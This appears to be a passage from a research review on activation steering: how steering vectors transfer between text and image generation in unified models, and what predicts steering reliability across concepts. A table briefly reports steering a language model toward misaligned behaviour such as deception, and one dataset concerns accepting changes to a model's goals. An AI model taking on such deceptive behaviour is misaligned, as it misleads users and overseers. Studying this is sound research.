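
| Concept | UniAR | Emu3.5 | Liquid |
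|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Emotion | 0.47 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Age | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Cleanness | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Chaos | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Depth | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.08 |
| Size | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| Position | −0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

Concepts with more similar vectors tend to transfer better, but the relationship varies by model and direction. Across all three models, the rank correlation between cosine similarity and recovery, averaged over both directions of transfer, was 0.38. In UniAR, it was 0.76 for text-to-image transfer, the strongest result, but only 0.17 for image-to-text. In Emu3.5 and Liquid, the text-to-image correlations were slightly negative, while the image-to-text correlations were 0.47 and 0.69, respectively.

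Some of these correlations depend on the denominator of the recovery ratio. When Zeng and colleagues correlated cosine similarity with the transferred vector's own AUC instead, UniAR's text-to-image correlation stayed high, at 0.80, but the image-to-text correlations fell to 0.04 in Emu3.5 and 0.35 in Liquid. Each correlation also rests on only seven concepts at three depths, and the depths are hardly independent. So the UniAR text-to-image result is fairly solid, and the others are weak.

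Steering can transfer between text and image generation even when the two vectors have a low cosine similarity. UniAR's text and image vectors for depth are almost at right angles (cosine similarity 0.03), yet recovery at those layers was 0.85 on images and 0.96 on text. The vectors may share only a small component that later layers respond to, with a high α compensating for its small size. They may also produce similar descriptions and pictures through different mechanisms, in which case successful transfer wouldn't show that the model has one shared direction for the concept.

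Combining the two vectors brought no improvement. For text generation, the AUC was 0.56 with the text vector alone, 0.47 with the image vector alone, and 0.55 with an equal mixture of the two. Mixing the text vector with a random direction gave 0.50, slightly better than the image vector alone.

### Vectors with no obvious counterpart

Happiness can appear in text or images, but the contrast between "I need to go" and "I gotta go" exists only in language. Zeng and colleagues made vectors for several concepts like these in one modality of UniAR and tried them on the other. They judged the results mostly by looking at examples, so the results don't show how reliably the method works.

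In text, the vector for formal language reduced the number of contractions across 20 messages from 49 to 0. When added to image tokens, it produced images of suits, dress shoes and neatly stacked laundry, although no prompt mentioned clothes or formality. Steering in the opposite, colloquial direction made scenes warmer and more cluttered.

A vector from English sentences and their French translations had a similar effect. Houses gained mansard roofs, a parked car became a vintage one, and signs filled with invented French-looking words. People also looked more feminine, which is unrelated to language. Scenes that the prompt placed in East Asia stayed there at every steering strength. A vector for English and Chinese mostly added lettering.

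To test transfer from images to text, the researchers made a low-resolution vector by reducing pictures to 48 by 48 pixels. When they added it to text tokens, descriptions of a day in the city shrank from 65 words to 36 and became vague, with a "blurry" view and a narrator who was unsure what was happening. Other vectors of the same size, including random ones, left the descriptions at 57 to 73 words, so the shortening wasn't a general effect of steering.

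The measured effect of a camera-height vector on text depended heavily on the test. The vector moved the viewpoint cleanly in images but left free descriptions almost unchanged. Zeng and colleagues then had the model complete "The shot was taken from" and compared the probabilities of "below" and "above". The share for "below" was 15% without steering and ranged from 1% to 89% at the strongest settings. Neither word was ever the most likely next token, so an evaluation based only on what the model writes would have found no transfer.

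These examples suggest that a vector often transfers a cluster of associations rather than a precisely matching concept. Formal language and formal clothes, for example, probably occur together in training data. Such vectors are interesting for studying a model but risky for controlling it, because nobody looking only at the sentence pairs would have expected the French vector to change how people look in generated images.

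### Why other studies find less transfer

Wang and Li (2026) found less symmetrical transfer in *Do Unified Multimodal Models Think in One Space?* According to Zeng and colleagues, the paper shows that text-derived vectors transfer well to image generation but image-derived vectors transfer poorly to text, including in autoregressive models. Wang and Li worked mainly with BAGEL, built both kinds of vector from short text inputs, and scored text with closed questions instead of free descriptions.

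BAGEL is unified in a weaker sense than UniAR. *UniSpace* (2026) describes it as using one kind of image representation to understand pictures and another to generate them, connected by shared attention. Each layer has one set of weights for text and image understanding and a second set for image generation. The model uses both sets to generate a picture but only the first to write text. Changing the first set's activations can therefore affect pictures, while anything present only in the second set's activations cannot directly affect text. This design would produce one-way transfer, from text to images, even without any inherent difference between words and pictures.

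Architecture can't explain all of the difference between the two studies, because Wang and Li also found limited transfer in autoregressive models. But the studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Image-to-text recovery at early and middle layers was only 0.37 to 0.59 in Emu3.5 and Liquid, so the clearest disagreement is about UniAR and the late layers of the other two models. Zeng and colleagues also took their image vectors from carefully edited pictures, which might give better vectors than text inputs do. The camera-height example shows that the text measure could matter too, though closed questions can be more or less sensitive than free text, depending on whether the score uses probabilities or only final answers.

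#### Facts edited in text

Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) report a more negative finding from changing weights instead of activations. In *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?*, they edited facts in three unified models. An edit might make a model complete a sentence as if apples were blue. They then asked for a picture of an apple without mentioning colour, and another model checked whether the apple was blue. Their benchmark, UniKE, has 2,971 subjects, covering visible attributes and relations such as a person's occupation.

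They tried three editing methods on each model. The table shows the one that worked best on pictures. In the last two columns, the edited model first generated text about the subject, then generated the picture with that text as an extra instruction.

| Model | Edit works in text | Picture shows the edit | Written reasoning states the edit | Picture after reasoning shows it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
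| Ovis-U1 | 72.2% | 9.7% | 53.6% | 28.3% |
| BLIP3o-4B | 76.3% | 18.5% | 53.2% | 19.3% |
| OmniGen2 | 76.4% | 11.5% | 58.9% | 17.9% |

One method reached about 92% text success on relations in OmniGen2, but the overall figures in the table are fairer to compare with the picture scores. Some of the gap also arises within text. An edit counted as successful if the first token of the new answer became the most likely next token after one specific sentence. Moving the subject into a realistic scene cut this success rate by roughly 70%, even with no picture involved. The new fact also appeared in the written reasoning less often than the original test suggested. Even when models could write the new fact, they usually failed to draw it. This agrees with *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation* (2026), which found that most unified models can answer a question correctly in one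 modality but not when the modality is switched.

In all three models, a language model processes the prompt and a separate diffusion network draws the picture. Gao and colleagues measured how much an edit changed the signal passing between the two. In Ovis-U1, the edit moved the average signal by a cosine distance of only 0.018 without reasoning and 0.154 when the model reasoned first. This was the largest increase among the three models, and Ovis-U1's pictures also improved the most. BLIP3o-4B had the largest change without reasoning (0.031) and gained the least from reasoning.

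Editing and steering differ in two ways that could explain much of the contrast with Zeng and colleagues' results. An edit to the text side has to travel from the prompt to the image generator, whereas a steering vector acts directly on the image tokens. An edit also has no strength setting for pictures. It only has to be large enough to change the next word, and the UniKE researchers didn't increase it until the apple changed colour. Zeng and colleagues did raise α when they applied text vectors to pictures, so a weak connection between modalities would show up as a wider range of strengths in their study and as a failure in UniKE.

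#### Where a new concept enters

Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where a New Concept Must Enter*, tested transfer in BAGEL with concepts the model could not have learned already. They gave invented names to 56 three-dimensional objects and trained the model either to draw each object from its name or to name it from a picture, then tested it on the other task. As with recovery, they divided the gain on that other task by the gain from training on it directly.

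Learning to name an object gave 54% of the possible gain in drawing it, and learning to draw it gave 36% of the possible gain in recognising its name. The difference was too uncertain to count as an asymmetry, but learning to draw helped models only to recognise names, not to produce them. These models picked the right name from four options 60% of the time, up from 25% before training. Their score for producing the name without options stayed at 14%, compared with 94% for models trained to name objects. A study that used only multiple-choice questions would have overstated the transfer from images to text.

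Qiu and colleagues also kept all the weights frozen and changed only the activations at the invented name, which is close to steering. Making the change at layer 7 of 28 let BAGEL draw the object, but making it at layer 14 or later had no detectable effect. Across 36 set-ups, transfer tended to be better when the name's activation more closely matched the model's encoding of the object (a rank correlation of 0.68), but forcing a very close match at the wrong depth produced no transfer.

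This cutoff doesn't apply to Zeng and colleagues' models, where text-to-image transfer was strongest in the middle layers and image-to-text transfer in Emu3.5 and Liquid was strongest in the late ones. The difference may come from which tokens are changed. A change at a name in the prompt has to happen before the image tokens have finished taking information from that name, while a vector added directly to the image tokens doesn't have that limit. The same reasoning may explain why early layers matter so much when researchers steer the images a vision-language model reads.

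The type of image representation is another likely cause. Among four unified models, Qiu and colleagues found a depth at which their change worked only in those that understand images through a semantic encoder, not in those that use codes trained to reconstruct pixels. UniAR, the only semantic model of the three that Zeng and colleagues tested, had the most balanced transfer, the strongest image vectors and the closest match between text and image directions. Both comparisons involve few models, which also differ in size and training data. Pixel-based tokens don't prevent transfer altogether, since text vectors slightly changed the images generated by Emu3.5 and Liquid, which use such tokens.

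## Which concepts steer reliably, and whether that carries over between modalities

The transfer experiments tested whether one vector works on both text and images. A separate question is whether the concepts that steer reliably in text also do so in images when each modality has its own vector. Two invented models illustrate how either can be true without the other. Percentages are the share of inputs on which a vector has the intended effect.

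| Model | Concept | Text vector on text | Image vector on images | Text vector on images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Happiness | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| A | Age | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| B | Happiness | 90% | 90% | 5% |
| B | Age | 50% | 50% | 5% |

In model A, text vectors steer images as well as image vectors do, but happiness is the more reliable concept in text and the less reliable one in images. Someone using this model could reuse text vectors on images but would have to test their reliability again. In model B, text vectors hardly affect images, but the concept that steers more reliably in text also does so in images. Steering images would therefore require new vectors, but the text results would help in choosing which concepts to try first.

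### Inputs that move the wrong way

Tan and colleagues (2024) measured the reliability of steering in language models early and thoroughly. They steered Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat on 40 datasets of two-choice questions, most of which each cover a single behaviour. If the slope of the logit difference against steering strength is negative for a question, the vector pushes the model away from the intended answer.

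In datasets where steering worked well, such as one about accepting harmless changes to the model's goals, the slopes formed a single cluster. In others, such as one about preferring immediate rewards, they formed two clusters far apart. Some datasets had a whole cluster of negative slopes, which explains how a vector can work on average and still so often have the opposite of the intended effect.

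Part of the spread came from the answer labels. Tan and colleagues randomised whether option A or option B showed the behaviour, but many vectors still worked better with one label than with the other. Suppose a vector moves the logit difference by 1 towards the behaviour and by 2 towards "A". The effect is +3 when A shows the behaviour and −1 when B does. The average is +1, so the vector looks useful even though it reduces the behaviour on half of the questions. A model's ordinary preference for "A" would change the logit difference before steering, but not how much the vector moves it.

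The two models largely agreed on which behaviours were steerable. The rank correlation between their slopes across datasets was 0.77, or 0.59 when the prompts differed from those used to make the vectors. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset rather than the model, which makes agreement between text and images more plausible. But both language models received the same questions, while a comparison between text and images has to use different examples for each, which makes it harder to separate the effect of the behaviour from that of the dataset.

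### Predicting success from the examples

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for properties of the examples that predict how well a vector will work. They used 36 datasets of the same kind and the same Llama model. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of all questions, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

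One useful predictor was directional agreement. The steering vector is the average of the differences in activations between paired examples, and directional agreement is the average cosine similarity between this vector and the individual differences. For example, two pairs with differences of (2, 1) and (2, −1) average to (2, 0), and each difference has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with that average. Pairs with differences of (2, 6) and (2, −6) have the same average, but it describes each pair poorly, with a cosine similarity of only 0.32.

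Braun and colleagues also measured how well the vector separates the positive examples from the negative ones. They projected the activations onto the vector and computed

d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √(½(σ₊² + σ₋²)),

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the average positions of the two groups and σ₊ and σ₋ are their standard deviations. Datasets with higher directional agreement or a higher d′ had larger steering effects and fewer questions that moved the wrong way.

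Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, adds detail but isn't an independent replication, because it uses the same datasets and model. A shortage of examples is unlikely to explain the failures. The main experiments used 250 pairs, and the thesis found that most vectors from 150 pairs were already almost identical to those from 500.

The thesis also found that, in a dataset that steered poorly, the positive and negative examples overlapped along the steering vector, but a linear classifier found another direction that separated them completely. This is another case where the activations contain the information but the difference of means is a poor way to control the behaviour.

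Changing how the examples elicited the behaviour had little effect on which behaviours steered well, but a large effect on which questions failed. The thesis compared seven formats, which combined instructions, worked examples and answers already filled in. Vectors for the same behaviour from different formats had cosine similarities as low as 0.07, but their success across datasets was strongly correlated, at over 0.8 for many pairs of formats. The correlations across individual questions were much more mixed, and some were negative. Even among the six datasets that steered best, between 9.5% and 22.5% of questions moved the wrong way, depending on the format.

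### Traits, roles and public figures

*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) covered a wider range of behaviours and found no link between the separation of the examples and steering success. Bas and Novak steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours and had GPT-4.1 rate its open-ended replies from 0 to 100. The correlation between separation and the average rating was −0.045.

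This conflicts less with the findings of Braun and colleagues than it seems to. Bas and Novak used the raw difference between the positive and negative examples, without dividing by the spread as d′ does. If one behaviour's examples are 10 units apart with a spread of 20, and another's are 2 apart with a spread of 0.5, the first has the larger raw difference but the second has the larger d′ (4 versus 0.5). Bas and Novak also describe their measure inconsistently, once as a difference in activations and once as a difference in ratings. They predicted the final rating rather than the change due to steering, so a model that is already agreeable will get a high rating for agreeableness even with a useless vector.

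The study's comparison between kinds of behaviour is more informative. The table gives average ratings for steering the model and for asking it to take on the behaviour instead.

| Kind of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Roles, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

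Bas and Novak conclude that steering works well for a model's general tendencies and badly for behaviours that require specific knowledge. The result for public figures supports this, since steering also worked worst for them when the researchers varied its strength. The ranking of personality traits is less certain. Across the strengths tested, roles and formatting habits reached the highest ratings, while personality traits peaked lower and declined earlier, so the ranking depends partly on the strength chosen.

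A reply could also rate highly for a trait and still be poor. Steering lowered the average ratings to 44 for relevance and 49 for coherence, compared with about 80 and about 88 for prompting.

It is unclear whether image generators show the same divide between general tendencies and specific knowledge. They do have usable directions for particular characters, since several methods can remove Snoopy from a picture. But removing a character is easier than producing one, because removal doesn't require the model to get the character's details right.

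### Linear accessibility

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, uses a model's output weights to predict where steering will work. Like Wang and colleagues, Billa uses the logit lens, which converts the activation at each layer directly into word scores, to see which word the model would choose if it stopped at that layer. Linear accessibility is the share of prompts for which this word is the correct answer, such as "France" for "Paris is the capital of".

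Billa tested 24 concepts that each had two possible answers. The steering vector for each concept was the mean activation on prompts with one answer minus the mean activation on prompts with the other. Billa then measured how much the vector raised the probability of the target answer. Across concepts, the rank correlation between the highest accessibility at any layer and the largest steering effect was 0.86 to 0.91 in five models.

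Some of this correlation comes from concepts that score near zero on both measures. Among concepts with an accessibility above 0.1, the correlation fell to 0.50–0.52 in Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-2.8B but stayed at 0.84–0.93 in Qwen-1.5B, Qwen-7B and Llama-8B. So in some models, linear accessibility is more useful for ruling out concepts that are unlikely to steer than for ranking the rest.

The measure also had clear failures. Grammatical gender had an accessibility of 0.50, but steering raised the probability of "she" by only 0.012. Billa attributes this to a starting probability of about 0.4, but that left room for a much larger rise.

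Like Tan and colleagues, Billa found that results carried over between language models. Accessibility in Gemma-2-2B predicted steering success in Qwen-7B and Llama-8B, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.88. But accessibility predicted steering success only when the tasks had the same form. Across five more varied tasks, including arithmetic and geography, the correlation was 0.18 and not statistically significant. This makes comparing text with images less promising, because the tasks differ even more.

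Directional agreement and d′ need only pairs of examples, so researchers can compute them for an image model without changing the definitions. Linear accessibility is harder to adapt because it relies on output tokens that name the concept. The same test would work for a vision-language model, which outputs words. UniAR and similar models also have output weights for image tokens, but no single image token means "happy". Most image diffusion models don't choose tokens from a vocabulary.

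### Concepts taken from pictures

In *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Deng, Ju and colleagues (2026) compared four kinds of visual concept in six vision-language models. For each concept, they took the difference between the model's mean activations on 100 pictures that showed it and 100 that didn't, then added that difference to the model's activations while it processed other inputs. They counted an attempt as successful if the model explicitly named the concept. The table gives the success rate at the best layer.

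| Model | Emotions | Objects | Styles | Abstract concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 79% | 64% | 22% | 24% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 56% | 61% | 29% | 17% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 67% | 65% | 56% | 16% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 73% | 40% | 12% | 28% |
| Gemma3-4B | 90% | 60% | 15% | 30% |
| Gemma3-27B | 87% | 64% | 20% | 36% |
| Average | 75% | 59% | 26% | 25% |

Emotions and objects steer more reliably than styles and abstract concepts in all six models. Emotions are more reliable than objects in five of the six, while styles are more reliable than abstract concepts in only two.

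The scoring may explain part of the gap. A person who sees a cat will usually mention it, but someone can describe a cartoon without using the word "cartoon", or a courtroom without mentioning justice. A vector for justice might change a description in the right way and still count as a failure because the description doesn't include the word.

Differences in the example pictures are another possible explanation, but a weaker one, because emotions steered best even though their pictures came from a general collection that includes landscapes and objects as well as faces. The object pictures came from image-editing datasets, where the two pictures in a pair are closely matched, and the pictures for abstract concepts came from a collection of stock photographs.

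Deng and colleagues also report that the best layer depends on the kind of concept. In the Gemma models, emotions steered best in the middle layers and abstract concepts near the end. Steering for objects peaked in the middle and again at the end, while the best layers for styles were spread throughout the network. The patterns were similar in the two Gemma models but different in other model families.

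They conclude that models store objects in a few layers and spread abstract concepts over many, but this difference depends on how the effect is measured. They calculated an index that is close to 0 if the effect is concentrated in a few layers and close to 1 if it is spread evenly. The index was 0.07 for objects and 0.43 for abstract concepts when calculated from success rates. It was 0.02 and 0.04 when calculated from the similarity between the output and the concept, and 0.93 and 0.94 when calculated from the change in the model's internal score for the concept's word.

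When Deng and colleagues subtracted vectors for objects, the models mentioned those objects much less often, especially with steering in the deeper layers, yet the internal score for the object's word rose to between a million and a hundred million. They interpret the rise as compensation, because the picture still contains the object and the model's attention may bring back the information that steering removed.

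The researchers did not test this explanation by measuring attention. Large values on this measure are also hard to interpret, because higher values don't reliably go with more frequent success. When they added vectors in Gemma3-4B, the measure was over a quadrillion times higher for objects than for emotions, but steering succeeded more often for emotions. The drop in mentions is therefore better evidence than the compensation.

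In another test, Deng and colleagues made a vector from geometry diagrams with and without auxiliary lines, the extra lines people draw to solve a problem. The vector made words such as "parallel" more likely but not words such as "connect", and the best model's accuracy rose by only 1.6%. This suggests that a vector can make a model more likely to describe something without helping it much to use what it describes.

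All of these vectors came from images, but the outputs were text. The study therefore shows which visual concepts steering can make a model write about, and the same concepts might rank differently in generated images.

### Classifiers and image generators

In image classification, how well steering works depends on the individual picture as well as the concept. Visual Sparse Steering, which steers CLIP using SAE features, leaves a picture unsteered if the SAE reconstructs it poorly, because steering it could lower accuracy. Reconstruction quality can therefore warn of problems with individual inputs, which directional agreement and d′ can't do because they describe a whole set of examples. The choice of feature matters too, since only about 10–15% of the CLIP features that Joseph and colleagues tested were steerable.

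For diffusion models, an average over all images can hide failures on particular prompts. For example, when Xue and colleagues steered the late blocks of Flux.1, the overall share of unsafe images fell slightly, but more prompts produced at least one.

Random noise makes reliability harder to measure in these models. If steering succeeds on 80% of pictures, it might work on 80% of attempts for every prompt, or it might always work for 80% of prompts and never for the rest. Distinguishing these cases requires generating several pictures per prompt. The two-choice tests in language models avoid this problem because the logits for a given question don't vary randomly.

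### The same concepts in text and images

The experiments of Zeng and colleagues allow a partial test of whether the same concepts steer well in both modalities, by comparing each concept's text-to-text score with its image-to-image score. They plot these scores as curves without listing the values, so readers can't compute a rank correlation from the tables. Readers could compute one from the judge's individual verdicts, which Zeng and colleagues have released.

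The tables omit recovery ratios where the native vector's AUC is below 0.2, so the gaps show which vectors fail within their own modality. Together with the reported averages, the gaps also show how many of the 72 combinations of concept, model and layer range pass this threshold.

| | Text vector passes on text | Text vector fails on text |
|---|---|---|
| Image vector passes on images | 60 | 4 |
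| Image vector fails on images | 3 | 5 |

Text and image results match in 65 of the 72 combinations, but this is weak evidence that reliability carries over, because in most of these matches the vector passes a low threshold in both modalities. All five combinations that fail in both modalities involve position (left or right). The other seven concepts produce three failures, each in one modality.

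Position also behaves differently in text and images. The image vectors for position pass in the early and middle layers of UniAR, while the text vectors pass in the early layers of Emu3.5 and the middle layers of Liquid. The two kinds of vector don't pass at the same layers in any model.

Colour in Liquid also behaves differently in text and images. The text vector fails on text in the early and middle layers, but colour changed the model's pictures more than any other concept did, according to the image-similarity measure. The prompts may be partly responsible, because a short description of a day in the city can mention a car without saying what colour it is, while a picture of a car always shows its colour. In the middle layers of Emu3.5, chaos fails only in images.

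A rank correlation would use more information than this pass-or-fail comparison, but it would still be hard to interpret. With eight concepts, it would have to exceed about 0.74 to be significant at the 5% level. A single concept that ranked last in both modalities would produce an average correlation of 0.33 even if the rankings of the other seven were unrelated. Pooling the three models would not give 24 independent data points, because they share the same concepts and examples.

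AUC doesn't measure reliability directly. One vector could score 0.5 by working on all 20 prompts at half of the steering strengths, and another could score 0.5 by working on half of the prompts at every strength. Only the second is unreliable in the sense Tan and colleagues studied. A proper comparison would fix the strength in advance and count the prompts on which the vector has the intended effect, no effect, or the opposite effect.

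As a rough test of the idea behind directional agreement on images, we can check whether vectors that are more stable across random halves of the pairs steer better. Position fits this prediction, because its image vectors had some effect in UniAR, where they were stable, and failed in Emu3.5 and Liquid, where they were less stable. Emotion fits less well, because its image vectors were also less stable in Emu3.5 and Liquid but still passed the threshold at every layer range.

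Stability predicted steering even less well in text. The position vectors were stable in all three models but barely steered text in any of them. Every sentence pair for position ends in the same two words, "left" and "right", so the vectors may be stable because they capture the difference between those words, rather than anything the model uses to describe a scene.

Stability is also a weaker requirement than directional agreement, because averaging reduces noise. If the individual pairs vary independently, the vectors averaged from two halves of 50 pairs each can have a cosine similarity of 0.91 even when a typical pair has a similarity of only about 0.4 with the steering vector. A better test would calculate directional agreement and d′ from the image pairs, then check whether these measures predict image-to-image success.

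### Concept, examples or judge

If a larger study found that the same concepts steer well in text and images, the reason might be the quality of the examples rather than the concepts themselves. Zeng and colleagues needed different image-editing models for size, depth and position because their usual one often got these wrong. They inspected every pair, so obvious mistakes are unlikely to explain their results. But an editing model and an image generator may handle the same concepts poorly, in which case the concepts with the worst examples would also be the hardest to steer.

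Results across the seven prompt formats in Braun's thesis suggest that the wording of the examples has little effect on which behaviours steer well. However, all seven formats used the same underlying questions. Testing whether the results depend on the behaviour or on those particular questions would require a second set of questions about the same behaviour.

Using the same judge for text and images could also create agreement between them. If the judge detects chaos poorly in both, chaos will seem hard to steer in both. Zeng and colleagues' check against human reviewers covered only ten pairs of outputs for each concept in each setting, too few to show whether the judge is equally accurate for every concept. The choice of measure clearly matters for some concepts. In Liquid, the image vectors for size and depth passed the threshold on the judge's scores, but the image-similarity measure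 did not change at any steering strength.

A stronger study would use two independent sets of examples for each concept in each modality and score the outputs in more than one way. With about 40 concepts, the same as the number of datasets Tan and colleagues used, a correlation of roughly 0.31 would be statistically significant.

The repeated sets would also show the highest correlation to expect between text and image scores. If the errors are independent, this limit is √(r_text × r_image), where r_text and r_image are the correlations between repeated measurements within each modality. With values of 0.8 and 0.5, the limit is about 0.63, so a measured correlation of 0.6 would mean that almost the same concepts are reliable in both modalities. If both values were 0.95, a correlation of 0.6 would mean that reliability depends substantially on the modality.
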